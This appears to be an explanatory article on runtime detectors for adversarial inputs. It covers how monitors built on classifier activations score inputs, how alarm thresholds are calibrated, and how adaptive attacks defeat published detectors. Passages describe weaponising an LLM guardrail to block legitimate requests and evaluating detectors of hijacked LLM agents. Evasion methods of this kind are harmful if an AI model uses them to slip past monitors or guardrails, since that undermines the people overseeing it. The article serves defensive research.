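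d² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

Suppose the average cat is at (2, 2) and the average dog is at (6, 2). The table compares a clean photo of a cat with an altered photo of a dog that the network labels "cat". All the numbers are invented.

| Image | Activations | Distance to cats, d² | Distance to dogs, d² | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | (3, 3) | 1.1 | 41.1 | 1.1 |
| Altered dog | (3, 1) | 10.0 | 14.4 | 10.0 |

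Both images are a straight-line distance of 1.41 from the average cat, so that measure cannot separate them. The altered dog's Mahalanobis score is nine times higher because one activation went up while the other went down.

Kimin Lee and colleagues justify the method by linking this distance to softmax. If each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of activations, and all the clouds have the same shape, the probability of each class follows the softmax formula. However, a softmax classifier need not produce such clouds. As a check, they gave each test image the label of the class with the nearest average, and these labels were about as accurate as the network's own.

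The full detector computes a score at each of several layers and takes a weighted sum. Before computing the scores, it nudges each input slightly towards the closest class, which helps separate clean inputs from abnormal ones. Setting the weights requires some adversarial examples, so the method makes some assumptions about the attack.

### Looking at the nearest neighbours

A class average says nothing about the immediate surroundings of an input. Xingjun Ma and colleagues, in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018), look at how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours. In a solid block it takes in eight times as many. Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, turns this growth rate into a number of dimensions. If r₁ to r_k are the distances from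 an input's activations to those of its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

LID = −1 / [ (1/k) × ( log(r₁/r_k) + … + log(r_k/r_k) ) ]

With four neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, the LID is about 3.5. With neighbours at 0.9, 0.95, 0.98 and 1, it is about 23. Adversarial inputs tend to resemble the second case, in which all the neighbours are about equally far away. The detector computes LID at each layer and trains a logistic regression classifier on the values for clean and adversarial inputs.

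Kimin Lee and colleagues compared LID with their own score on a CIFAR-10 classifier. They first trained both detectors on each attack in turn, then on the one-step attack alone. The figures are AUC, in percent.

| Attack | LID, same attack | Mahalanobis, same attack | LID, one-step only | Mahalanobis, one-step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Repeated-step | 96.3 | 99.6 | 95.4 | 98.9 |
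| DeepFool | 88.5 | 91.6 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 82.2 | 95.8 | 77.5 | 93.9 |

The Mahalanobis score did better throughout, though both detectors lost much of their ability to spot DeepFool when they hadn't trained on it.

LID has performed worse in other tests. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found it ineffective against adversarial inputs crafted on a different network, an approach many black-box attackers use. They also report problems when the attack aims for different levels of confidence in the wrong label. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, tested LID on another CIFAR-10 network and measured an AUC of only 73.6% against the one-step attack, even though the training set included that attack. The 99.7% result came from a different network and perturbation size, and the drop suggests that LID depends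 heavily on such details.

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) finds the training images with the most similar activations at each layer and counts how many have a label other than the one under consideration. Suppose it looks up 50 neighbours at each of four layers, and 30 of the 200 have a label other than "cat". The method then does the same count for a separate set of clean images, using their known labels. If 12% of those images have at least 30 neighbours with a different label, "cat" gets a credibility of 12%. The procedure comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique for turning any score into a calibrated measure of confidence. A reviewer can also look at the neighbours to help explain an alarm.

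In tests by Yun and colleagues, this method detected projected gradient descent attacks on CIFAR-10 barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 51.2%, but its AUC reached 78.0% on ImageNet. It also needs a lot of memory, because it stores 1,024 numbers for each of 40,000 reference images. That is about 41 million values, nearly 24 times the number of parameters in the 110-layer CIFAR-10 network used in those tests.

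### Recording which patterns are normal

Researchers in formal verification, who usually prove properties of software and hardware, developed monitors that store a simpler record. A neuron's output after ReLU is either zero or positive, so a layer's state can be written as a string of 0s and 1s. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) run the training images through the trained network and store the strings that occur for each class. At runtime, the monitor raises an alarm if a new input's string is not among those stored for the predicted class.

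A large layer has so many possible strings that even ordinary inputs often produce new ones. The monitor can therefore also accept strings that differ from a stored one in at most γ places. With γ = 1, a monitor that has stored 1011 also accepts 0011, 1111, 1001 and 1010. A binary decision diagram, a compact way to store large sets of strings, keeps the check fast but becomes impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues suggest monitoring only the neurons that most influence the predicted class.

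On-off strings discard the size of each activation. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes monitors that store the range of values each neuron took in training, and *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses two bits per neuron to record which of four intervals a value falls in. For each training image, the 2020 monitor also stores every pattern that a change of up to Δ could produce, so an input that close to a training image is guaranteed not to trigger an alarm. This can prevent false alarms from slight camera noise, but a monitor with one list for all classes will also accept any adversarial copy of a training image within the same tolerance.

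These monitors look for unfamiliar inputs in general, so they can miss an adversarial input that reuses familiar patterns. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes SafetyNet, which is designed specifically to detect attacks. It converts activations from the network's late ReLU layers into discrete codes and trains a classifier to recognize the codes that adversarial images produce.

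*NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) looks for invariants, which are regularities that hold for clean inputs. It checks the values within each layer and the relation between consecutive layers. Layers have different sizes, so NIC attaches a small extra classifier to each one that translates its activations into class probabilities. If the probabilities at one layer favour "cat" and those at the next strongly favour "truck", the pair is suspicious. NIC learns the normal values and pairs from clean inputs alone, so it needs no examples of attacks. According to *NeuroTrace*, the extra classifiers only approximate the original network and may add redundant information that makes detection harder.

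### Rebuilding earlier layers from the last one

Comparing layers is also the idea behind *A Few Large Shifts*, first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026. An earlier detector, in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces* (2018), had already followed the way activations change from layer to layer. Yun and colleagues measured where a perturbation grows. They took a clean image x and an altered copy x′ and calculated the change at layer k and its growth at the next step:

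d_k = ‖z_k(x′) − z_k(x)‖² / D_k

A_k = d_{k+1} / d_k

D_k is the number of activations in layer k. If the average squared change is 0.01 at one layer, 0.02 at the next and 0.4 at the one after, it grows by a factor of 2 and then 20.

To find out how much growth is normal, they cropped, flipped and added random noise to clean images, then set a limit for each step at three standard deviations above the average. Across three image collections and four networks, 3.6% of these harmless changes exceeded the limit at any step, compared with 87.5% of attacks. On average, the largest jump accounted for 70% of an attack's total growth. The low rate for harmless changes is partly due to the limits being set from the same three kinds of change. The rate for attacks is more informative, and it ranged from about 76% for the Carlini and Wagner attack to 99.9% for projected gradient descent.

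The jumps were most common at the last step on CIFAR-10, where activations turn into class scores, but at the first step in two of the ImageNet networks.

A detector can't calculate A_k at runtime because it doesn't have the clean original. Yun and colleagues replace A_k with two scores that require the input alone.

**Recovery testing.** For each of several earlier layers, a small network R_k learns from clean images to reconstruct that layer's activations from those of the last hidden layer. The reconstruction error is

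e_k = ‖z_k − R_k(z_L)‖²

If an attack changes the later layers abruptly, they no longer match the earlier ones and some of the errors should grow. The score combines the size of the errors with how unevenly they are spread over n layers:

RT = [ log n − H(softmax(e)) ] × log(average of e)

H is the entropy, which is largest when all the errors are equal. With errors of 1, 1, 1 and 1, the first factor is zero, and so is the score. With errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the score is about 0.78.

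**Logit-layer testing.** No later layer exists from which to reconstruct the class scores, so the detector tests them by altering the image. It learns up to a handful of image transformations that leave predictions on clean images stable while still changing the intermediate activations. For each transformation g it measures Δℓ, the change in the prediction, and Δz, the average change in the activations. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, the score is

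LT = average over g of log( H × Δℓ / Δz )

where H is now the entropy of the original prediction. The score is high if the network was unsure and a small internal change moves its answer a lot.

The detector ranks each score against those of clean images, converts the ranks into values on a standard bell curve, and adds their squares. Squaring makes an unusually low score count as suspicious too.

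#### Results against ordinary attacks

On CIFAR-10, the combined score had an AUC of 99.85% for the one-step method and 99.99% for AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. For Square, an attack that uses only the classifier's outputs, its AUC was 95.95%, while BEYOND, the detector that compares an image with 50 altered copies, had 99.27%. On ImageNet, the combined score's AUC was 99.99% for projected gradient descent and 91.19% for the Carlini and Wagner attack, where BEYOND had 95.46%. The new detector's main advantage over BEYOND is that it is smaller, adding about 1.5 times the classifier's parameters rather than nearly 12 times.

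At a fixed threshold the results are more mixed. With a false-positive rate of 5% and a budget of 8/255, the detector flagged 99.3% of images from projected gradient descent, 90.5% from the Carlini and Wagner attack, 88.9% from AutoAttack and 84.8% from the one-step method. The share of clean images correctly labeled fell from 92.5% to 88.7%. Even at a false-positive rate of 50%, the detector missed 6% of the AutoAttack images. That would cap the AUC at about 97%, so the test that gave an AUC of 99.99% must have differed in some way.

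Changes in image quality also cause false alarms. With a threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary clean images, the detector flagged 79% of pixelated images and 35% of noisy ones. Resetting the threshold using images of the same quality brought both rates back to about 5%.

#### Results against attackers who know the detector

Yun and colleagues also attacked the classifier and detector together, with a budget of 8/255. They took images that the classifier had labelled correctly and counted how many the attack failed to turn into undetected errors. This measure is more generous than robust accuracy with detection, because it doesn't penalize false alarms on clean images.

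One attack, Orthogonal-PGD, adjusts its steps so that fooling the detector interferes less with fooling the classifier. The other directly minimizes

−L(x + δ) + λ × score(x + δ)

where L is the classifier's loss and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to the detector. The ranges in the table cover three values of λ.

| Classifier | Attack | False-positive rate | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
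| Ordinary | Orthogonal-PGD | 5% | 33.7% |
| Ordinary | Direct | 5% | 20.7–23.4% |
| Ordinary | Direct | 25% | 44.5–54.3% |
| Adversarially trained | Direct | 5% | 93.3–93.6% |

With an ordinary classifier, the direct attack therefore succeeds more than 75% of the time at a 5% false-positive rate. Raising the false-positive rate to 25% stops about half of the attacks, but then only 72% of clean images get a correct label.

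The attacker faces a conflict between raising the classifier's error and lowering the recovery score. In 99.8% of 1,000 successful attacks that ignored the detector, the directions that would achieve these two goals were largely opposed. But the conflict was evidently too weak to protect an ordinary classifier.

BEYOND stopped a reported 19.5% of attacks with an ordinary classifier and 93.2% with an adversarially trained one, so the choice of detector seems to matter much less than the choice of classifier. This experiment did not include the adversarially trained classifier alone, so it is unclear how much the detector contributed to the 93.2%. A separate experiment measured this contribution more clearly. An adversarially trained classifier resisted 55.9% of attacks alone and resisted or flagged 83.1% with the detector, a gain of 27 percentage points. Better attacks may well lower these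 figures, given how other detectors have performed under adaptive attack.

### Classifying a graph of the whole computation

A detector can also use the whole path an input takes through the network, which *NeuroTrace* records as a graph. The nodes are the neurons, or groups of neurons called channels, whose activations exceed a threshold. Each node stores a summary of its activations, including their average and the share that are zero. A link joins two nodes if one feeds into the other, and stores the weight of that connection. A CIFAR-10 image produces a graph of about 2,300 nodes and 109,000 links.

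A graph neural network, which repeatedly updates each node using information from its neighbours, then classifies the graph as clean or adversarial. For each of six attacks on CIFAR-10, the designers trained it on 800 clean and 800 adversarial graphs and tested it on 200 of each. The AUC was at least 99.4% for all six attacks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught between 89% and 99% of the adversarial inputs, although that rate corresponds to only two of the 200 clean images.

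The designers also trained the detector on white-box attacks and tested it on black-box ones, then did the reverse. The AUC stayed above 99.7%, which suggests that different attacks disturb the network in similar ways. But the reported percentages are consistent with a test set of only 30 clean and 30 adversarial images, which would be too few to measure a low false-positive rate.

The attacks were also unusually easy to spot. They could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual limit of 8/255, and noise of that size is plainly visible. Smaller perturbations may leave weaker traces in the network's activity. The designers did not test the detector against an attacker who knows about it.

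The detector's running time is unclear. *NeuroTrace* reports that graph extraction takes 15 to 25 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image when images are processed in batches, but its end-to-end measurements range from 16 to 21 seconds. At 16 seconds or more, the detector would be too slow to screen live traffic. *NeuroTrace* recommends it for audits and investigations, where the stored graph is also useful as a record of what the network did.

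### Replacing the network

The meaning of an activation depends on the network that produces it. Two networks with the same architecture and equal accuracy may use different neurons for the same feature, so a detector built on one can fail on the other. Operators often replace their models, and each replacement can make the existing detector useless.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, measured this problem and tried to reduce it. Their detector reads activations at four points in a network and compresses each set into a node of 128 numbers. It links the nodes according to how similar they are, and a graph neural network judges the result. When a new classifier arrives, the graph network stays as it is. The operator trains only the layers that compress the new activations and a small correction for each node:

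corrected node = v_new + 0.1 × tanh( R(v_new, v_old) )

Here v_new comes from the new classifier and v_old from the old one, both for the same image, and R is a small trained network. The tanh function's output stays between −1 and 1, so no number in the node can change by more than 0.1.

The tests covered three image collections and three network replacements, such as replacing an 18-layer network with a 34-layer one. All the attacks targeted the classifier and the detector together.

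| Detector on the new classifier | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Old detector, reused directly | 0.299 |
| New detector, trained from scratch | 0.840 |
| Old detector, adapted | 0.877 |

The reused detector usually gave clean images higher suspicion scores than adversarial ones. The test itself caused part of this failure, because some of the compression layers started from random values when the two networks had different layer sizes. But the AUC was only 0.444 when the detector was moved from an 18-layer network to a 34-layer one, where the layer sizes matched.

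Adapting the old detector worked modestly better overall than training a new one. With only 1% of the training data, about 420 images for CIFAR-10, the new detector did better, scoring 0.789 against 0.764, but the adapted detector was ahead from 5% upwards. The CIFAR-10 comparison somewhat favours adaptation, because the adapted detector had trained for fifteen rounds in total, ten of them before adaptation, and the new one for only five. Even the adapted detector was right only 71% of the time at a fixed threshold.

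Adaptation also adds computation at runtime, because the correction needs v_old for every input and the operator has to keep the old classifier running alongside the new one. The gain over retraining was largest in the move to MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, but that is also where running a second, larger network would be the greatest burden.

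## How is the alarm threshold set, and what happens after an alarm?

The system raises an alarm when an input's suspicion score exceeds a threshold, which designers usually set using only clean inputs.

### Calibrating on clean inputs

The operator sets aside n clean inputs that played no part in building the detector, computes their scores and sorts them from lowest to highest. For a target false-positive rate α, the threshold is the score with rank

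k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 clean inputs and a target of 1%, k is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score. The detector flags any later input that scores higher. The rule comes from conformal prediction, and Yun and colleagues use it for their layer-comparison detector.

The rule works because, if a new clean input comes from the same source as the 999 calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all 1,000 scores. The detector flags the input only if its rank is 991 or higher, which has a chance of 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Ties can only lower that chance. This holds however the detector computes its scores, but a 1% target requires at least 99 clean calibration inputs. With fewer, k is larger than n, so the rule sets the threshold at infinity and the detector never raises an alarm. A 0.1%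 target requires at least 999.

The proof assumes that future clean inputs are exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning that every ordering of the combined inputs is equally likely. This assumption fails if conditions change after calibration. It also fails if the designer trained the detector on the calibration inputs, because the detector would probably give those inputs unusually low scores.

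Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average false-positive rate over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, as Bates, Candès and colleagues note in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021). With 999 calibration inputs and a 1% target, about one operator in twenty will get a true false-positive rate above 1.6%. When Yun and colleagues calibrated on random sets of 100 images with a 5% target, the rate averaged 5.25% but exceeded 8.3% for one set in twenty. With sets of 1,000 images, the 8.3% figure fell to 6.2%. An operator who draws an unlucky set will keep getting too many false alarms while using it, because, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the same calibration set affects the verdict on every input. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter method that keeps the rate within its target for, say, 95%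 of operators, though it may catch fewer attacks.

Meeting the 1% false-alarm target does not guarantee that a detector catches many attacks. A detector that gave every input a random score would meet the target and catch only 1% of attacks.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 90% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 5%. The detector raises 90 true alarms and 49,995 false ones, so about one alarm in 556 is real. The table shows what happens at lower false-positive rates if the detector still catches 90 attacks.

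| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 49,995 | 1 in 556 |
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | about 1 in 2 |

A threshold that raises fewer false alarms also catches fewer attacks. When Yun and colleagues lowered their false-positive rate from 5% to 1%, the share of one-step attacks their detector flagged fell from 87% to 58%.

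The share of alarms that are real is the detector's precision. If π is the share of inputs that are attacks, and TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The AUC does not depend on π because it compares one random attack with one random clean input, as if the two were equally common. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured the consequences for detectors that read the records of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. One detector had an AUC of 0.879, yet it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions. Another, with an AUC of 0.936, would raise about 3.2 at the same rate of hijacking. In eleven published evaluations they examined, attacks or anomalies made up between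 16% and 86% of the test samples, far more than most services are likely to see.

Precision also depends on which clean inputs the detector receives. The detector with an AUC of 0.879 had a precision of 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them looked suspicious.

Computer security has had this problem for decades. Stefan Axelsson described it for network intrusion detectors in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-positive rates of around 1 in 100, and a few reached 1 in 1,000. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious computer commands that produced far more false alarms than its designers had expected, though they still preferred extra work for analysts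 to missed attacks. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends that researchers report precision and compute the AUC only up to a false-positive rate that operators could tolerate.

A threshold that allows more false alarms is worthwhile only if attacks are common or very harmful. At a 1% false-positive rate, the system that Yun and colleagues tested correctly labelled and accepted 91.8% of clean images, and either correctly labelled or rejected 71.4% of images from the one-step attack. At 5%, the figures were 88.5% and 91.5%. If all errors are equally harmful, the 5% threshold is better only when attacks make up more than about 14% of inputs. With one attack per 10,000 inputs, it is better only if a successful attack does as much harm as losing about 1,600 correct answers on clean images.

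An operator who reviews inputs in batches can directly limit the share of alarms that are false. Each input gets a p-value, roughly the share of calibration inputs that score at least as high. Bates and colleagues prove that applying a standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, to these p-values keeps the expected share of alarms that are false below a chosen level. With a 10% limit in the example above, the procedure would flag the attacks only if their p-values were about 1 in 100,000 or lower. The smallest possible p-value with n calibration inputs is 1/(n + 1), so the operator would need about 100,000 clean calibration inputs.

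### When clean inputs change

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) lists ways a camera's images can come to differ from the training data, including snow, fog, nightfall, faulty pixels and pedestrians in winter clothes. Some changes trigger far more alarms than others. With the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, the detector of Yun and colleagues flagged most pixelated images, but only 5.2% of those with altered brightness and 6.5% of blurred ones. Random noise of up to 32 steps out of 255 raised the rate to 17.5%. Rare attacks call for stricter thresholds, but with the threshold set for 1%, the same noise raised the rate to 12.4%, more than twelve times the target and a larger proportional rise than at 5%.

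Noise doesn't affect every detector this way. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports an accuracy of 96.4% and an AUC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise. An alarm caused by poor image quality can also be useful. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) found that its detector scored corrupted images differently depending on whether they harmed the classifier's performance, and proposed using the scores to measure that harm.

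New equipment and new users cause similar problems. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) cites networks for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that failed on images from unfamiliar equipment. A detector calibrated on the old equipment may fail too. Abbasi and colleagues tested their agent detectors on areas of work missing from the training data, such as medicine or coding. For the detector with an AUC of 0.879, the false-positive rate rose from 12–32%, depending on the area, to 50–72%. Users' wording also matters. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guardrails, which are models that screen text for a chatbot, on harmless prompts. One guardrail, Granite, wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one suspicious-looking word and 10.6% of those with three. A service for security engineers would therefore probably have more false alarms than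 one for cooks.

The usual remedy is to recalibrate on clean inputs from the new conditions, which Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest doing at set intervals. But if recalibration raises the threshold, more attacks may get through. When Abbasi and colleagues reset thresholds using 200 unlabelled sessions from each new area, one detector caught 12% to 27% of attacks, compared with 68% in familiar areas. An attacker could also raise the threshold by hiding attacks among the calibration inputs. With 999 calibration inputs and a 1% false-alarm target, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, so ten hidden attacks could raise it to the level of their scores.

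### Choosing a response

The simplest response to an alarm is to reject the input. This works if the user can try again or prove their identity in another way, and if a missing answer does less harm than a wrong one.

Asking a person preserves more of the service, but people are slow. If each review takes 30 seconds, the 50,085 alarms in the first example would take 417 hours. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the 1,090 alarms would take nine hours. Alarms also tend to arrive together, because a change in conditions affects many inputs at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation first. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests created a backlog, and the delays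 added to the congestion. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes cars standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing, and a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that some blocked one another. Waymo paused the service and later gave its cars information about power cuts so they could act more decisively. A detector that sends its alarms to people could create the same kind of backlog, although this incident involved no adversarial inputs.

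Stopping can therefore be dangerous, and so can other fallbacks. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, simulated a drone that had to cross a busy road. If its vision failed, it could land safely on either side but not on the road. When a controller planned the emergency landing only after the failure, the drone landed on the road. Sinha and colleagues' controller always kept a safe landing within reach. It slowed the drone before the road and let it cross only when it could reach the far side without vision.

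They also simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway, guided by a network trained only on clear mornings. In rain or snow, an alarm made the aircraft brake to a stop, which it could do without the camera. They calibrated the alarm on 100 practice runs, using the moments when the network first failed, so their guarantee limits missed failures instead of false alarms. With a 10% limit on the chance of an unsafe run, no aircraft left the runway in the tests, and over 80% of those that braked would otherwise have failed. The guarantee holds only if future failures resemble those in the practice runs. That is a reasonable assumption for weather, but an attacker can cause a different kind of failure.

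A second sensor can let the system keep working after an alarm. A laser that measures the distance to an obstacle doesn't depend on the camera image, so altering only that image cannot fool it. Ferreira and colleagues describe backup sensors as a remedy for hardware faults, but not for familiar objects with unfamiliar features, such as pedestrians in winter clothes.

If the damage from an attack can be reversed, the system can answer immediately and log the alarm for later investigation. Abbasi and colleagues assume this arrangement, with analysts reviewing finished sessions, so a true alarm exposes an attack without preventing it. Analysts can also use the logs to find attacks that the detector missed. The system can also repair the output instead of raising an alarm.

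### Alarms as a weapon

An attacker may want to trigger the alarm. This can be easier than evading a detector, because the attacker only has to raise the score and doesn't need the classifier to make a particular mistake. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) demonstrates such an attack on Llama Guard 3, a guardrail for language models. An attacker with full knowledge of the guardrail could produce short, harmless-looking strings that made it block over 97% of legitimate requests. The attacker would have to get such a string into other people's requests, for example by tampering with the templates their software uses.

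*From Shield to Target* (2026) describes attacks that make a guardrail run a very long analysis, which delays other users and raises the operator's costs. A timeout limits the delay, but the operator must then either accept unchecked inputs, which lets attacks through, or reject them, which completes the denial of service. Attackers can also trigger alarms deliberately to hide a real attack in the reviewers' queue. Limiting how many reviews one account can trigger would help, unless the attacker acts through other people's requests.

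### Delay and computing cost

Detectors differ widely in speed. In the CIFAR-10 timings in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, feature squeezing took 5 milliseconds, MagNet 12 and BEYOND 152. If those times are per image, checking a million images would take 1.4 hours with feature squeezing and 42 hours with BEYOND. BEYOND would also be too slow for a car that has to react within tens of milliseconds.

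A detector can sometimes be made much smaller with little loss in performance. Yun and colleagues shrank the networks that reconstruct earlier layers until the detector had 4% as many parameters as a 110-layer classifier, and its AUC fell by 0.2 percentage points. But on a compact classifier designed for phones, shrinking the detector to 7% of the classifier's size lowered the AUC by 9.7 points.

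An operator can also run a fast detector on every input and a slow one only on the inputs that the fast one flags. If the fast detector takes 5 milliseconds and flags 5% of inputs, and the slow one takes 152 milliseconds, the average delay is under 13 milliseconds. But flagged inputs still wait 157 milliseconds, and the slow detector never runs on an attack that the fast one misses.

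## Do detectors still work when the attacker knows about them?

Most of the detection rates given so far come from tests with attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. Since 2017, outside researchers have tested many published detectors with adaptive attacks, which are designed to fool the classifier without triggering the detector. Nearly all of the detectors caught far fewer attacks than their designers had reported.

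### Why a fixed attack is a weak test

Robust accuracy with detection depends on every allowed change to an image. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 lets most of an image's 3,072 colour values take any of 17 levels, which allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images. A standard attack tries perhaps a few hundred of these and returns one. Even if the detector flags that one, nearly all the others remain untested.

Standard attacks return unusual images. Projected gradient descent keeps raising the classifier's error, so the classifier ends up abnormally sure of the wrong label. The Carlini and Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so the image ends up abnormally close to a class boundary. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that both oddities are easy to detect, but that an attacker can avoid them by aiming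 for the confidence and boundary distance of a typical clean image.

They add that for any attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it but isn't robust. An extreme case would be a detector that stores every image from a published attack and flags exact matches. It would have a true-positive rate of 100% on those images and no false alarms, but changing one pixel in an image would defeat it.

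*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends testing a defence with an attack designed after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of it and respecting only the stated limits on the attacker. If the detector later changes, the test needs a new attack. The paper also recommends combining attacks image by image. Suppose one attack beats the system on images 1 to 40 in a 100-image test set, and another beats it on images 41 to 80. Each attack alone leaves a robust accuracy of 60%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image reduces it to 20%.

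### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detectors in 2017. They had to rebuild seven of them because the designers had not released their code. They first used their own attack, which was stronger than those most designers had used, without trying to evade the detectors. Even so, six of the ten did much worse than their designers had reported. The network that Metzen and colleagues attached to a classifier's inner layers caught 99% of images from two simpler attacks. Against the stronger attack, it caught 81% and flagged 28% of clean images. Carlini and Wagner found this detector hard to train, so a better-trained copy might have done somewhat better.

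They then attacked each detector directly, and all ten failed. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits. Since the attacks nearly always succeeded, Carlini and Wagner measured robustness by how much an attacker had to change an image, on average, to fool both the classifier and the detector. The table gives this as an L2 distance for four of the detectors.

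| What the detector uses | Images | Change needed without it | Change needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second network that reads the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| A second network that reads activations | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| How common the last layer's activations are | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Disagreement when parts of the network are off | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

At 3.81, people begin to notice that something is wrong with the digit. The CIFAR-10 change remained invisible.

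Some detectors relied on a quirk of the data. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel split images into principal components, which are patterns ranked by how much they vary across a collection, and found that the low-ranked ones contributed more to adversarial images than to clean ones. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST and traced it to the blank margins around the digits. Pixels there are almost always zero in clean images, but standard attacks change them slightly. On CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the frame, the difference disappeared. The detector based on common activations also failed on CIFAR-10, where it scored adversarial images as more normal than the originals 80% of the time.

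Feinman and colleagues' detector, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the outputs disagree, was the most resistant. It still caught 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it. They worked out that the attack's goal was badly suited to their search method, and with a better goal the attack succeeded 98% of the time. A designer who had stopped after the first attempt could have honestly reported that the detector resists adaptive attacks. On CIFAR-10 the successful attack needed changes about five times larger than before, though still invisible, and Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector they had not completely broken.

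### Thirteen defences in 2020

Designers took the criticism seriously. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observed that most proposed defences soon failed, and published a guide to testing them, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Tramèr and colleagues then picked thirteen defences from leading conferences, several of them detectors, and found a better attack on every one. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results.

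One detector adds random noise to an image and flags the image if the class scores shift too much. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255. They had tried an adaptive attack, but it still maximized confidence in the wrong label, which made it detectable. Tramèr and colleagues instead aimed for class scores typical of a clean image from another class. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the images. A version with ten kinds of noise caught only 10%, because running more tests on each image requires a looser threshold for each test to keep false alarms down. When the attack also aimed for scores that stay stable under noise, the detection rate fell to zero.

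Another detector flagged an image if noise changed the prediction or if the image was too hard to push across a class boundary. Its designers tested it with an adaptive attack that optimized four objectives at once, which is difficult to do well, and their code left out a standard part of projected gradient descent. A simpler attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the images.

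Tramèr and colleagues had expected a third defence to withstand their attacks. It uses one adversarially trained detector per class, and its designers had tested it carefully. But the designers' attack tried to fool the detectors for every incorrect class, although fooling one was enough. Attacking one class at a time lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, at a false-positive rate of 5%. In a version where the detectors also choose the label, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone. Giving the attack more steps and starting points lowered these figures by only about one more percentage point, so they may be close to the true values.

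Hidden gradients had made other defences look stronger than they were. If a defence includes a step such as rounding, the gradient that guides a white-box attack may be zero or meaningless, and the attack fails even though adversarial inputs exist nearby. One of the thirteen defences is a classifier that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so a tiny change to the image makes its outputs jump. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for the adversarially trained version. An attack that could handle the jumps reduced this to 0.16%, so the added step had removed the benefit of adversarial training. Detectors often contain similar steps. Yun and colleagues, for example, used a smooth approximation of the ranking step in their layer-comparison detector when they attacked it, so that the attack would have a usable gradient.

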